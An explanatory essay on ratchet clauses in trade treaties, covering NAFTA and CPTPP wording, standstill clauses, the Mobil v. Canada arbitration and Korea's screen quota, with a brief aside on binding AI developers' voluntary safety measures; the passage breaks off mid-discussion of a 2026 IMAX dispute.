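# Ratchet clauses in trade and investment treaties, and whether AI developers' voluntary safety measures should be locked in the same way

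## How a ratchet clause works in a trade treaty

A ratchet clause is a provision in a trade or investment treaty that stops a government that has loosened a restriction on foreign firms from tightening it again. The loosening becomes binding even if it happens years after the treaty came into force and no partner country asked for it. The European Commission's *Ratchet clause*, an undated glossary entry, gives the example of a country that promises to let foreigners own 30% of domestic companies and later decides on its own to allow 40%. From then on, it may not lower the limit below 40%.

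The best-known ratchet clause is in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which bound Canada, Mexico and the United States from 1994 until a successor replaced it in 2020. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific countries signed in 2018, uses almost the same wording.

### Obligations everywhere, except where listed

A ratchet clause is part of what trade lawyers call a negative-list treaty. The governments accept general duties towards foreign investors and service suppliers in every sector. Each government then attaches a list of its own laws that break these duties but that it means to keep.

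The main duty is national treatment. Article 1102 of the *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*, as published by Global Affairs Canada, requires a government to treat investors from the other two countries no worse than its own investors in like circumstances, from the founding or purchase of a business through to its sale. A law that limits foreigners to 30% of a telephone company's shares breaks this duty, because domestic buyers face no such limit. A second duty, most-favoured-nation treatment, forbids treating one country's investors worse than another's. Article 1106 bans performance requirements, which are conditions on investors such as buying local goods or reaching a given share of domestic content. Article 1107 bans rules that reserve senior management posts for people of a particular nationality.

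If a government lists a law that breaks one of these duties, the law is called a non-conforming measure, and the entry that protects it is called a reservation.

Anything a government leaves off the list is not exempt from the treaty's obligations. According to *Preserving Flexibility in IIAs* (2006), a study of investment agreements by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, a government that forgets to list a restriction must either repeal it later or risk a legal challenge. The obligations also apply to sectors that emerge after the treaty comes into force, unless the government has reserved them in advance. To draw up the list, a government must search all its existing laws. UNCTAD considers this a heavy task for poorer administrations, although it sees some value in the audit.

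According to the explanatory notes to Annex I in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, each entry names the sector, the duties that the law would otherwise break, the level of government, and the law itself, and then describes the law. (The title refers to the TPP, an earlier agreement that supplied most of the CPTPP's text.) The entry covers the law as it stood on the day the treaty came into force, with all amendments up to then. It also covers subordinate measures, meaning regulations, guidelines or decisions made under the listed law, and a large arbitration against Canada centred on this provision.

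### The formula, limb by limb

NAFTA's ratchet clause is Article 1108(1). Its counterparts in the CPTPP, as set out in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, are Article 9.12(1) for investment and Article 10.7(1) for services sold across borders. Each article states, in three parts, when the treaty's general duties do not apply. None of them forbids anything or uses the word "ratchet".

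Limb (a) exempts any existing non-conforming measure, but national laws qualify only if they are listed in Annex I. NAFTA gave states and provinces two extra years to list theirs, though UNCTAD reports that the three governments eventually abandoned the plan for provincial lists and let the existing measures stand. Local governments never had to list anything under either treaty. Most importantly, the limb covers only existing measures, so it does not exempt a restriction passed after the treaty enters into force.

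Limb (b) exempts the continuation or prompt renewal of such a measure. Some restrictions lapse unless a legislature renews them, and without this limb a government could lose the right to keep one merely because it expired. The renewal must be prompt, so a government that lets a restriction expire and brings it back several years later would have trouble claiming the exemption.

Limb (c) exempts an amendment to a law "to the extent that the amendment does not decrease the conformity of the measure" with duties such as national treatment. Conformity means how closely the law complies with those duties. A 40% cap on foreign ownership conforms better than a 30% cap, and having no cap conforms fully. So a government may amend a listed law as long as the amendment makes it no worse for foreigners.

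Under this limb, an amendment must leave the law no worse than it was "as it existed immediately before the amendment", and this wording creates the ratchet. Each time a country loosens a restriction, the looser version automatically becomes the standard for the next amendment, without notice to the other parties or negotiation.

The entry in Annex I does not change when this happens. It may still describe a 30% cap long after 40% has become the binding figure, so anyone checking what a government may lawfully do has to read the history of the domestic law as well as the treaty. The government cannot rewrite the entry on its own. Under Article 9.12(7) of the CPTPP, changes to the lists must go through the treaty's ordinary amendment procedure, which requires the other parties' agreement.

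Repeal is the extreme case because it leaves the government with no listed restriction to continue, renew or amend. A later law to the same effect would be a new measure, and none of those three exceptions would cover it.

### Standstill and ratchet compared

Suppose a telecommunications law caps foreign ownership at 30% when the treaty comes into force, and the government has listed the law in Annex I. Five years later, the government raises the cap to 40%. Three years after that, a new government wants to lower it to 35%.

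Under a standstill, a restriction may not become stricter than it was on a fixed date, usually the date of entry into force. The cap was 30% on that date, so the later cut from 40% to 35% is lawful, and the government could go back to 30%. Under a ratchet, the comparison is with the 40% that applied just before the cut. Because a 35% cap is less open to foreigners than a 40% cap, limb (c) does not cover the amendment, and the cut is unlawful.

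| Step | Cap on foreign ownership | Lowest cap allowed afterwards under a standstill | Lowest cap allowed afterwards under a ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| First amendment | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Proposed second amendment | 35% | Lawful | Unlawful |

A standstill clause differs from a ratchet clause by only a few words. It measures conformity as it existed "at the date of entry into force" instead of immediately before the amendment. The services chapter of Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* contains both wordings, because an annex to the chapter gives Vietnam the standstill version for its first three years under the treaty.

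In symbols, let *r*₀ be how restrictive the law is at entry into force, and *r*ₜ how restrictive it is after the *t*-th amendment. For every *t*, a standstill requires *r*ₜ ≤ *r*₀, while a ratchet requires *r*ₜ ≤ *r*ₜ₋₁. Because the ratchet applies to each amendment in turn, *r*ₜ can never exceed the lowest value since entry into force. If restrictiveness is the share of a company closed to foreigners, the example runs 70, 60, 65. The last figure is below 70, which satisfies the standstill, but above 60, which breaks the ratchet. Both rules set a ceiling on how restrictive the law can be. The standstill ceiling stays at *r*₀, while the ratchet ceiling falls with every loosening and does not rise again.

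A single amendment can loosen one restriction and add another. A government might raise its cap from 40% to 49% and, in the same bill, require foreign-owned firms to buy local equipment. The law may then be more favorable to foreigners overall, but it contains a new performance requirement. The phrase "to the extent that" suggests splitting the amendment, so that the exemption covers the higher cap but not the new requirement. The CPTPP's wording supports that reading slightly better than NAFTA's, because it requires no loss of conformity with one duty *or* another, while NAFTA joins the four articles with "and". Neither text settles whether a tribunal could offset losses under one duty with gains under another.

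Limb (c) also makes no exception for a loosening that a government meant as a trial, or for one that turned out badly. But it applies only to the duties it names. A government that has opened its telephone market can still impose stricter technical or consumer rules on every operator, foreign and domestic, because such rules do not treat foreigners worse and need no exemption.

When an amendment falls outside the exemption, the ordinary duty applies again. In the example, the government has broken national treatment. Under both treaties, a foreign investor who has lost money because of the breach can claim damages from the government before a tribunal, a process called investor-state arbitration. An investor who planned to buy 38% of the company while the cap stood at 40% would be an obvious claimant. Under NAFTA, the investor has three years to bring a claim from the time it knew, or should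 have known, of the breach and the loss; under the CPTPP, it has three and a half. Investors can use arbitration under the CPTPP only for breaches of duties in the investment chapter, so only another government can bring a complaint under the services chapter.

### Why Annex II entries escape

Governments that want to stay free to change their rules in a sector list it in Annex II. Article 1108(3) of NAFTA and Article 9.12(2) of the CPTPP exempt any measure that a government "adopts or maintains" in the sectors or activities listed there, which covers both new and old laws. Neither provision contains the word "existing" or a clause on amendments, so a new measure is not compared with an earlier version of the law. If telecommunications were in Annex II, the government in the example could go from 30% to 40% to 35%, and then to zero.

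Under a later paragraph in both treaties, however, a new measure in an Annex II sector may not force a foreign investor, because of its nationality, to sell an investment it already holds when the measure takes effect. The investor who bought 38% under the 40% cap can keep the shares even if the government lowers the cap for later buyers.

Annex II is difficult to use because a government must decide while negotiating the treaty which sectors it may later want to close. Moving an entry from Annex I to Annex II afterwards requires a treaty amendment. Government procurement and subsidies stay outside the ratchet without being listed, because both treaties exclude them entirely from national treatment.

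### The contrast with the WTO services agreement

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which all members of the World Trade Organization have signed, takes the opposite approach. A government commits to opening only the sectors it lists in its schedule, and only on the terms it writes there.

The terms a government promises under the GATS need not match its law. A country whose law allows 40% foreign ownership can promise 30%, or 20%, or make no promise at all. UNCTAD calls what a government actually does its "applied" policy and what it has promised internationally its "bound" policy. The GATS lets a government keep a gap between the two indefinitely, and in many service sectors the gap has widened since the 1990s because governments opened their markets without updating their promises. If a government that promised 30% raises its cap to 40% and later cuts it to 35%, no other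 member has grounds to complain, because 35% is still above what it promised.

A negative list with a ratchet removes most of that room. Annex I lists actual laws, so a country's commitments initially match its practice. If the country later liberalizes a listed law, its commitment tightens to match, and it can't then return to the more restrictive version. For this reason, UNCTAD considers a GATS-type list generally more development-friendly, though it adds that a government with enough information could in theory reach the same result with either type.

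### Where the clause comes from

UNCTAD dates the ratchet to NAFTA. That seems right for the automatic formula in limb (c), but the effect is older. In December 1961 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, adopted a binding code on removing controls on capital movements. A companion code covers services. The *Decision of the Council Adopting the Code of Liberalisation of Capital Movements* (1961), last amended in 2019, also sets general obligations and lets members list reservations to them. Article 2(b) lets a member lodge a reservation only when the code gains a new item, when the obligations for an item grow, or when they first apply to that member. The exception is a separate group of operations, List B, for which a member may lodge a reservation at any time.

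The OECD's user's guide to the codes (OECD 2023) derives the rule against bringing back a dropped restriction from Article 2(b), which lets a member lodge reservations only on the occasions it specifies. No article states the rule explicitly. A member that narrows or deletes a reservation therefore cannot later widen or restore it. Members must also submit their remaining restrictions to periodic review by the others, who press for their removal. The guide calls the combined result a "ratchet effect".

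So the codes are an earlier form of the ratchet, with some differences. They lock in liberalisation through the list of reservations, which a committee of member governments updates after each member reports its changes, whereas under NAFTA the change in domestic law is enough. Private investors cannot bring claims under the codes and must go through their own governments. Article 7 of the codes also allows a member to withdraw a liberalisation measure that has caused serious economic and financial disturbance, or to suspend such measures temporarily when its balance of payments is deteriorating badly. An undated OECD brochure counts 30 uses of this clause since 1961. List B gives members further room to add restrictions, mainly on short-term financial operations and purchases of real estate by non-residents, much as Annex II does in the later treaties. The NAFTA formula has no equivalent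 of Article 7, so a government in trouble has to look for an exception elsewhere in the treaty.

### The case for the clause, and UNCTAD's warning

The European Commission argues that a ratchet keeps an agreement up to date. Commitments normally record how open a market is when the parties negotiate, so without a ratchet they would fall behind as the parties opened their markets further. The OECD focuses more on investors. Someone who builds a factory abroad needs to know that the rules that allowed it will still be in force in ten or twenty years, so a promise the government cannot take back is worth more to them than a policy it can change after an election.

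Both arguments describe a benefit to the foreign side. The benefit to the government loosening its restrictions is less obvious. Here the OECD relies on a broader belief that opening a market is good in the long run for the country that opens it, so members should do it without waiting for a concession in return. If that is true, a government loses very little by being unable to reverse the change. The OECD guide acknowledges that the codes' success could be due to how alike their members were.

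In 2006, UNCTAD doubted that the drawbacks of a ratchet were small for developing countries, and gave two reasons. First, where a sector's regulator is new and nobody yet knows what opening the market will do, a government may find out only afterwards that it needed a restriction. Under a ratchet, foreign investors can challenge its attempt to restore that restriction. Second, without a ratchet, a government in trade talks can offer to bind a market opening it has already made at home and ask for something in exchange. A ratchet binds the opening automatically, so the other side gets it without giving anything in return, and the government loses what UNCTAD calls negotiating "clout".

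UNCTAD bases its warning on how the clause works. Its study names no country that had suffered either loss and says only that a ratchet "may" have these effects. The first part of the warning is still hard to answer, because the OECD's argument depends on the loosening being a good idea, and in the sectors UNCTAD worries about, a government cannot know that in advance. Annex II is the obvious protection, but it helps only a government that foresaw the problem before it signed.

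A similar choice now arises for companies that develop advanced AI. Several of them promise certain tests and safeguards in published documents, and sometimes they do more than they promised. The question is whether these extra measures should become binding once adopted, so that a developer could add safeguards but not remove them. The treaty clause lowers the maximum level of restriction a government may impose, whereas this rule would raise the minimum level of safety a developer must maintain. Developers, like governments, would know about the rule before deciding whether to do more.

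## Mobil v. Canada: research spending in offshore oil

NAFTA's ratchet applies when a government amends a listed law. But governments often change their rules without amending a law, because the law leaves the details to a regulator. In 2012 an arbitration tribunal considered whether a regulator that had been lenient under a listed law could become stricter without a change in the law. It ruled against Canada, two to one, and so applied something close to the ratchet to rules the amendment clause does not cover.

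### A vague law and two vague plans

The case concerns two oil fields off the coast of Newfoundland. In 1985 the federal and provincial governments signed the Atlantic Accord, an agreement on managing the offshore oil and sharing the revenue. Parliament put it into law in 1987 through the Accord Act, and the province later passed a matching statute. The two statutes set up a regulator, the Canada-Newfoundland Offshore Petroleum Board, to decide which projects go ahead.

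Section 45 of the Accord Act bars the Board from approving a project without a "benefits plan". The plan must ensure that the company spends money in the province on research and development, and on education and training. The Act sets no amount or formula. Because NAFTA bans performance requirements, Canada listed the Act in Annex I. In his *Partial Dissenting Opinion*, Philippe Sands, one of the three arbitrators, called the entry broad because it set no upper or lower limit on the spending and contained no promise to phase the requirement out.

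The Board approved the benefits plan for the first field, Hibernia, in 1986, more than seven years before NAFTA took effect. It approved the plan for the second, Terra Nova, in 1997. Mobil, a subsidiary of the American company Exxon Mobil, held about a third of Hibernia and 19% of Terra Nova. Murphy Oil, another American company, also had interests in both.

Neither plan fixed an amount for research spending. The operators of Hibernia undertook to do research as needed and to give local suppliers priority consideration. The Board's general guidelines of 1986, 1987 and 1988 set no spending levels either. In practice, the companies decided how much to spend. According to Sands, they spent quite large sums at first, but the amounts fell sharply over the years.

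In November 2004 the Board responded with new Guidelines. *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion* (Bankes 2013) explains that under these Guidelines the Board calculated each project's spending target from Statistics Canada's figures on average research spending in the industry. The target applied during exploration, development and production. An operator that spent less had to pay the difference into a fund run by the Board. The Board also had to approve individual items before the money counted towards the target. The Board made compliance a condition of the authorization to produce oil, which an operator normally had to renew every three to five years.

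Sands observed that the Guidelines brought spending back to its earlier level. Mobil complained that it now had to pay for research that neither project needed.

The operators first argued in the Newfoundland courts that the Board had no power to issue the Guidelines. They lost at trial and on appeal, and in February 2009 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case. By then Mobil and Murphy had also begun arbitration under NAFTA. According to the case summary in Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, they put their past and future losses at about C$66 million.

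### What all three arbitrators agreed on

The companies argued that Canada had broken its duty to treat foreign investors fairly by not keeping the rules for offshore oil stable. The tribunal unanimously rejected this argument. Nobody in government had promised the companies that the rules would stay the same, and the tribunal held that the duty of fair treatment was never meant as "a guarantee against regulatory change".

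They also agreed that the Guidelines were a performance requirement banned by Article 1106, because they made investors buy or use local services. Canada had argued that research and training were not "services" in this sense, and that a company might meet its target without buying anything locally, for example by doing the research itself. The tribunal could not see how a company could spend millions of dollars on research in the province without using local goods or services. Article 1106 does let a government make local research a condition of receiving a subsidy or another advantage, but not an outright requirement.

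The Guidelines therefore broke NAFTA unless Canada's Annex I entry protected them.

### How earlier leniency became part of the standard

Both sides accepted that the Guidelines did not amend the Accord Act, so the ratchet clause did not apply to them directly. The Guidelines were a subordinate measure, a term that appears in the notes to NAFTA's Annex I but not in its investment chapter. Under those notes, a listed measure "includes any subordinate measure" that a government adopts or maintains "under the authority of and consistent with the measure".

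The case depended on what "the measure" meant at the end of that phrase. Canada argued that it meant the Accord Act alone. That reading would have protected the Guidelines, because even the majority found nothing in them inconsistent with the Act. The companies argued that it also included the Board's decisions approving the two benefits plans. The tribunal put the question to the parties in writing in June 2011, eight months after the hearing, and invited Mexico and the United States to comment, but both declined.

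The majority, Hans van Houtte and Merit Janow, sided with the companies. They first reasoned that a government "maintains" a subordinate measure already in force when NAFTA began, such as the Hibernia approval, and "adopts" a later one, such as the Terra Nova approval or the 2004 Guidelines. Annex I can protect both kinds.

The majority then asked whether the Guidelines had been made under the authority of the Accord Act, and accepted the Newfoundland courts' ruling that they had. But it rejected Canada's further argument that the same judgments settled whether the Guidelines were "consistent with the measure". It held that, to qualify for protection, a rule had to be valid in domestic law and also meet the treaty's own test of consistency.

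The decisive step relied on the word "includes". If a listed measure includes qualifying subordinate measures, each one becomes part of the measure once it qualifies. The Board's approval of the Hibernia plan qualified, so from then on "the measure" meant the Act plus that approval, and any later rule for Hibernia had to be consistent with both. The same was true of Terra Nova and its plan.

The majority gave two supporting reasons. First, the Accord Act names benefits plans as the means of carrying out the spending requirement, so the plans were relevant to what the Act required. Second, a comparison with the Act alone, which the majority called "a superficial and partial examination of the legal system", would leave out most of the rules that governed the projects.

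A tribunal comparing the Guidelines with the Accord Act alone would almost always find them consistent, because the Act would permit almost any level of required spending. But the benefits plans called for research as needed, and a requirement to spend a fixed share of revenue looks like a different kind of obligation.

### The changes that passed and the combination that failed

The majority asked whether the new rules enlarged the part of the regime that broke Article 1106, and whether the added burdens were incompatible with what the companies had faced before. It did not treat every additional burden as inconsistent with the earlier plans.

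According to Bankes, three of the changes would have been acceptable on their own: the Board could change how it calculated the required spending, extend the requirement from exploration to development and production, and even require the companies to spend more.

The Guidelines failed because the majority held that several changes, taken together, were "a fundamentally different approach to compliance". The Board had tied the spending target to an industry average, so it no longer depended on what each project needed. The amounts were much higher than they would have been under the plans. The Board had also tightened monitoring and reporting, and operators now had to get their spending approved in advance.

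The majority did not say how much of an increase would have been too much, and acknowledged that there was no bright line. Sands found five different wordings of the test in their text. Under one, the question is whether the new rules extend the non-conformity of the legal framework, and under another, whether they significantly alter the companies' legal obligations. A regulator could tell from the decision that it may ask for somewhat more than before, but not how much more.

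This makes the majority's test looser than the ratchet for amendments. If Parliament had amended the Accord Act to raise a fixed spending requirement by 1%, the increase would have fallen outside the exemption. In the notation used for the ratchet, an amendment must satisfy *r*ₜ ≤ *r*ₜ₋₁. For subordinate measures the majority's approach comes closer to

*r*ₜ ≤ min(*r*₀, …, *r*ₜ₋₁) + *m*,

where the *r* values are the restrictiveness of successive rules for the same project, and *m* is a margin that nobody has defined. The formula is rough, since the majority cared about the character of the burdens as well as their size. But it shows why a regulator could not simply return to its old position in small steps. The most lenient earlier decision would stay in the comparison, and the steps would eventually use up the margin.

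Alexandre Genest, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, was harsher in a comment published with UNCTAD's *Mobil v. Canada*. He considered the test nearly identical to the one for amendments and called the result a second one-way ratchet. He is right about the direction, since leniency lowers the limit in both cases. But his description of the test does not fit the changes that the majority would have allowed one by one.

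### Sands's dissent

Sands thought that the Guidelines needed to be consistent only with the Accord Act. His main argument was that NAFTA contains two different tests. For an amendment, limb (c) compares the law with how it stood immediately before. For a subordinate measure, the notes to Annex I require that it be made under the authority of the parent measure and be consistent with it, but they don't require a comparison with earlier practice. The drafters could have included such a comparison, as they did in limb (c). All three NAFTA governments had also told the tribunal that a new subordinate measure could impose heavier burdens than the one before it.

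He added that the notes use "the measure" only once, for both requirements. But the majority had tested authority against the Act alone and consistency against the Act plus the benefits plans.

Canada could also have listed the Board's decisions if it had wanted them to count as part of the reserved measure. Elsewhere in Annex I, it listed oil and gas regulations by name, and Mexico and the United States listed similar instruments. In Sands's view, the majority gave a regulator's unlisted decisions the same force as an act of Parliament.

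The word "includes" is the weak point in his reading, and he admitted that it introduced "a hint of uncertainty". He argued that the drafters used the word to stop anyone from claiming that Annex I protected the Accord Act but none of the rules made under it. On this view, the note exists to protect subordinate measures, so it would be odd if each rule it protected became a new limit on the regulator. That seems the better reading, because it gives "includes" a sensible purpose and doesn't assume that the governments created a second ratchet in an explanatory note without mentioning it.

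Much of the dissent concerns the consequences of the majority's reading. Sands described the listed law as a ceiling that stays fixed unless the government has promised to phase the restriction out. Under the majority's approach, each new subordinate measure that qualifies "lowers the ceiling" for the companies it covers. His example was the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the United States had listed in Annex I and under which American regulators have issued rules for decades. Each new rule would have to be consistent with every earlier one that applied to the same activity. The majority declined to consider how their reading would affect laws that were not in dispute.

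Another problem was that NAFTA does not require governments to list or publish their subordinate measures, so an investor could not look up the standard that a new rule had to meet. Genest pointed to the same difficulty for governments. To be safe, a regulator would need a register of everything it had ever decided under a listed law, and would have to check each new rule against all of it.

Sands's last example was a new American company opening an oil field off Newfoundland after 2004. The company would have no earlier benefits plan to rely on, so the Board could apply the Guidelines to it in full. But Mobil, working in the same waters under the same Act, could claim compensation for having to follow them. Sands found nothing in NAFTA to suggest that the governments had intended this result.

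### The fear of circumvention

Genest reports that the majority took this approach because it worried that governments would otherwise use subordinate measures to get around the strict test for amendments.

If subordinate measures need only fit the listed law, the ratchet binds governments less when their laws leave more to officials. Suppose a listed law says only that a minister may set a limit on foreign ownership by regulation. The minister could raise the limit from 30% to 40% and later cut it back to 30% without triggering the ratchet, because nobody has amended the law. If the statute itself had set the limit, the country could not have returned to 30% after raising it to 40%.

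Sands's dissent does not remove that problem. His answer is in effect that the governments accepted it. The text of Canada's entry was open-ended, and the other two governments could read it. His own account of the drafting weakens this answer a little, because he understood that each government had chosen its reservations without formal negotiation. Mexico and the United States may have seen how broad Canada's entry was without having had much chance to bargain over it.

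Still, the facts do not look like evasion. The Accord Act had left the amount of spending open since 1987, well before NAFTA took effect, so Canada did not move a rule out of the statute to escape the ratchet. The Canadian courts had also confirmed that the Board already had the power to issue the Guidelines, which means it was not using them in place of an amendment.

Genest also thought the majority relied too heavily on NAFTA's general aims, such as removing trade barriers and increasing investment. Those aims will always favor a narrow reading of a reservation, although a reservation exists to keep a restriction in place despite them. The tribunal in another NAFTA case, *ADF v. United States*, had warned in 2003 against letting the treaty's general objectives override its specific rules.

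### What the ruling cost Canada

The companies had asked for compensation for the remaining life of the two fields, with losses projected as far ahead as 2036. The majority refused to estimate losses that far ahead because those losses depended on oil prices, exchange rates, production volumes and the Board's future decisions. It would compensate only for "actual" losses, meaning money the companies had spent or were firmly obliged to pay.

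In February 2015 the tribunal awarded C$13.893 million to Mobil and C$3.401 million to Murphy for the period from 2004 to 2012. With interest, the total came to about C$19 million. The tribunal calculated the loss as the difference between what the Guidelines required the companies to spend and what they would have spent anyway. Sands noted that this was odd, because under the old plans the companies themselves decided how much to spend, so Canada owed them more if they would have chosen to spend less.

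Canada asked the Ontario Superior Court of Justice to set the award aside, arguing that the majority had exceeded its powers by using the wrong standard of comparison. The judge dismissed the application in *Attorney General of Canada v. Mobil et al* (2016), because a court could intervene only if the tribunal had decided something outside its jurisdiction, and the parties had asked the tribunal to decide what the reservation meant. The judge did not rule on whether the majority had read NAFTA correctly. According to Global Affairs Canada, the government paid in April 2016.

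By then a second arbitration was under way. In July 2012, six weeks after the ruling on liability, Mobil had asked the Board to stop applying the Guidelines to it. The Board refused within days, pointing out that the Canadian courts had upheld the Guidelines and saying that it did not intend to waive any of the operators' obligations. A NAFTA tribunal can award money or the return of property, but it cannot order a government to repeal a rule, so the Board could keep applying the Guidelines.

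Mobil filed its new claim in January 2015. The *Decision on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2018), issued through ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, records that Mobil eventually sought C$19,883,897 for its losses from 2012 to the end of 2015, more than the first tribunal had awarded it for the previous eight years. Canada objected that Mobil had known about the Guidelines since November 2004, so the three-year limit for claims had expired in 2007. It also argued that the first tribunal had already considered and rejected a claim for these later losses. Mobil answered that Canada kept breaking the treaty for as long as the Board enforced the Guidelines. It also relied on the first tribunal's statement that the companies could bring new proceedings as further losses became actual.

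In July 2018 the second tribunal decided against Canada on both points. Canada had already accepted that it could no longer dispute liability if this happened, so only the amount of Mobil's losses remained to be determined. The second tribunal therefore did not re-examine the majority's reading of Annex I either.

Under the 2012 ruling, the Board could therefore go on requiring the research, but the federal government would have to compensate the American investors for the extra cost. Operators expected Hibernia to produce oil until 2040, so the amount owed could keep growing for decades.

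### Discretion that nobody decided to give up

Bankes, who found the dissent persuasive, compared a regulator's power under a listed law to a full box. On the majority's approach, the first time the regulator uses the power, everything it did not use disappears from the box, and later rules have to fit into what is left. The comparison exaggerates a little, since the majority would have allowed some increase in spending, but it captures what is unusual about the case. Canada lost room to regulate because a regulator had asked for less than it could have, whereas under the amendment clause a government loses room only when it changes a law.

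Nobody involved had chosen that result. When the Board approved the Hibernia plan in 1986, NAFTA did not exist, so the officials who accepted a loose promise of research "as needed" could not have known they were setting a limit under a future treaty. The Terra Nova approval came after NAFTA, but it concerned only one oil field. Neither decision involved a vote in Parliament or a change to Canada's entry in Annex I.

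The Board also had an ordinary reason to start with a light requirement. When a project begins, a regulator does not know how much research the field will need or how much the operator will do voluntarily. It can ask for a general commitment and tighten the rule if the results disappoint. The Board did roughly this, acting when spending fell. Under the majority's approach, that sequence is risky, and a cautious regulator would do better to demand a lot from the first company at the outset, even if it doubted the demand was necessary.

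The limit also applied only to the Board, which was restricted by its own undemanding rules. The companies had spent heavily in the early years, but they were not obliged to continue because no rule had required that spending.

Bankes was especially concerned about Canada's northern territories. Under a separate oil and gas statute, which Canada had also listed, the federal government had for years asked exploration companies there for only vague commitments to local benefits. If a later government, or a territorial government that took over the power, wanted firmer commitments, the old practice might already have limited what it could require. Bankes thought a future tribunal might decide differently, however, because Canada's entry for the north also covered laws it had not yet passed.

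### Treaty wording since the case

In the commentary that opens the UNCTAD discussion, Lise Johnson gave two reasons why the ruling might have less effect than its critics feared. A respected arbitrator had dissented, and the majority had said that whether earlier subordinate measures mattered would depend on the facts of each case. She still advised governments that disagreed with the majority to publish their interpretation of these provisions and to word future treaties differently. It might be enough to clarify that a new subordinate measure must be consistent with the listed law, regardless of earlier measures under that law.

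The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 kept the main ratchet. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, Article 14.12(1)(c) repeats NAFTA's test for amendments, except that it joins the four protected duties with "or", as the CPTPP does. Like NAFTA's version, it does not mention subordinate measures. Article 14.10 still forbids governments from making investors buy local services.

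The more important change for Canada is that Article 14.2(4) of CUSMA lets investors use arbitration only for legacy and pending claims and for certain disputes between Mexico and the United States. Once the legacy claims are over, an American oil company that objects to a stricter Canadian guideline will have to persuade its own government to take up the complaint.

The CPTPP gives Canada less protection, because foreign investors can still bring claims under it. A Japanese company facing a stricter rule under a listed Canadian law could ask a new tribunal to compare that rule with the regulator's earlier decisions. The 2012 ruling would not bind the tribunal, which could follow Sands instead.

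## Film and television quotas in South Korea and Australia

Film and television quotas are easier to follow than the Hibernia dispute, which was hard to settle partly because neither the law nor the benefits plans contained a number. South Korea makes cinemas show Korean films on a fifth of their screening days, and Australia makes commercial television networks fill 55% of their main channels' schedules with local programmes. Both countries listed these quotas in Annex I of their trade agreements with the United States, and neither figure has changed since.

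### From 146 days to 73

The government both raised and lowered the Korean quota before the trade agreement. When the quota began in 1966, cinemas in Seoul had to show Korean films on at least 90 days a year and those in Busan on 60. The government cut the requirement to 30 days in 1970, then raised it to 121 in 1973 and 146 in 1985, according to The Asia Business Daily's *211 Screen Quota Defense Materials Released by Video Archive*.

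In 1998 the United States demanded that Korea abolish the quota. Carolyn Kim, who describes the demand in *Building the Korean Film Industry's Competitiveness* (2000), thought Korea should agree and subsidise its filmmakers instead. The government resisted until 26 January 2006, when the finance minister, Han Duck-soo, announced that the requirement would fall to 73 days in July. According to VOA's report that day, *한국정부, 스크린 쿼터제 현재 절반으로 축소*, the United States had refused to open trade talks unless Korea reduced or scrapped the quota. The US trade representative, Rob Portman, welcomed the decision in a USTR statement as good news for Korean filmgoers and the US film industry.

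HanCinema's *Korea to Halve Screen Quota* reported that Han ruled out abolishing the quota completely and called it a legitimate tool. His deputy called the film industry "selfish" for opposing the cut. Filmmakers replied that Mexico's film industry had nearly collapsed after losing government support under NAFTA, Kim Ji-hyun reported in *Seoul to halve screen quota*. They were convinced that the same would happen in Korea within about ten years.

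The government offered the industry a support fund, financed partly by a levy of about 3% on cinema tickets, according to Screen Daily. The Seoul Theatre Association announced that its members would keep to the old quota, as Jean Noh (2006) reported. That promise had no legal effect on the quota Korea could set later, because the ratchet applies to what a government requires, not what cinemas choose to show.

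### What the Korean listing locks

The screen quota is the last entry in Korea's Annex I, which the American International Trade Administration (2023) publishes. Under this entry, cinemas must show Korean films for at least 73 days a year "at each screen". Korea listed the quota as a performance requirement and as a limit on market access. Market access is a separate duty in the services chapter that restricts numerical limits on suppliers.

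The entry names both the film promotion act and Article 19 of its implementing decree. Listing the decree matters because it contains the quota fraction, which the government can change without a vote in the National Assembly. In the Newfoundland case, the arbitrators had to decide how a regulator's unlisted decisions affected a listed law. Korea listed the decree itself, so any change to the fraction in Article 19 is plainly an amendment.

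The agreement took effect on 15 March 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)*. It uses NAFTA's test for amendments, so Korea can't raise its quota from 73 days to 74, let alone return to 146. Korea may cut the quota to 50 days, but it could not then go back to 73. A standstill would also have ruled out an increase to 74 days, but it would have allowed Korea to return from 50 to 73.

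The ratchet therefore did not cause the 2006 cut. Korea made the cut to get the talks started, almost six years before the agreement was in force, and a plain standstill clause would have bound Korea to the reduced quota just as firmly. The opponents' coalition told culture360, an arts website, that it would press the National Assembly to write a 146-day quota into the film act in October 2006. If that failed, it would try to block the trade agreement before the negotiators' deadline the following spring, but neither plan worked.

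The decree requires a screen to show Korean films on a fifth of its annual screening days, which comes to 73 only if the screen is open all year. A screen that opens on 300 days must show them on 60. If Korea replaced the fraction with a flat 73 days for every screen, the usual figure of 73 would stay the same, but screens open for less of the year would face a stricter rule.

Korea's entry for broadcasting differs slightly because it includes cuts that the negotiators agreed in advance. Terrestrial broadcasters must fill 80% of their hours with Korean content, and cable and satellite operators must fill 50%. But Korea promised that by the day the agreement took effect, it would require no more than 20% Korean content for films on cable and satellite channels, and no more than 30% for animation.

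### The argument over IMAX screens

In 2026 the quota became a public issue again because of one cinema. CGV Yongsan in Seoul has the only screen in Korea that can show the full frame of Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*, and tickets kept selling out. By 20 August the screen had shown Korean films on only 35 days, and Yun (2026) calculated in *We'd Like to Show More 'Odyssey,' But… The 20-Year-Old Screen Quota Dilemma* that it needed 38 more before the end of the year. In October the cinema replaced the film on that screen with a low-budget Korean thriller while people were still queuing for it, according to Moon (2026) in *Why Seoul's biggest Imax screen pulled 'The Odyssey'*.

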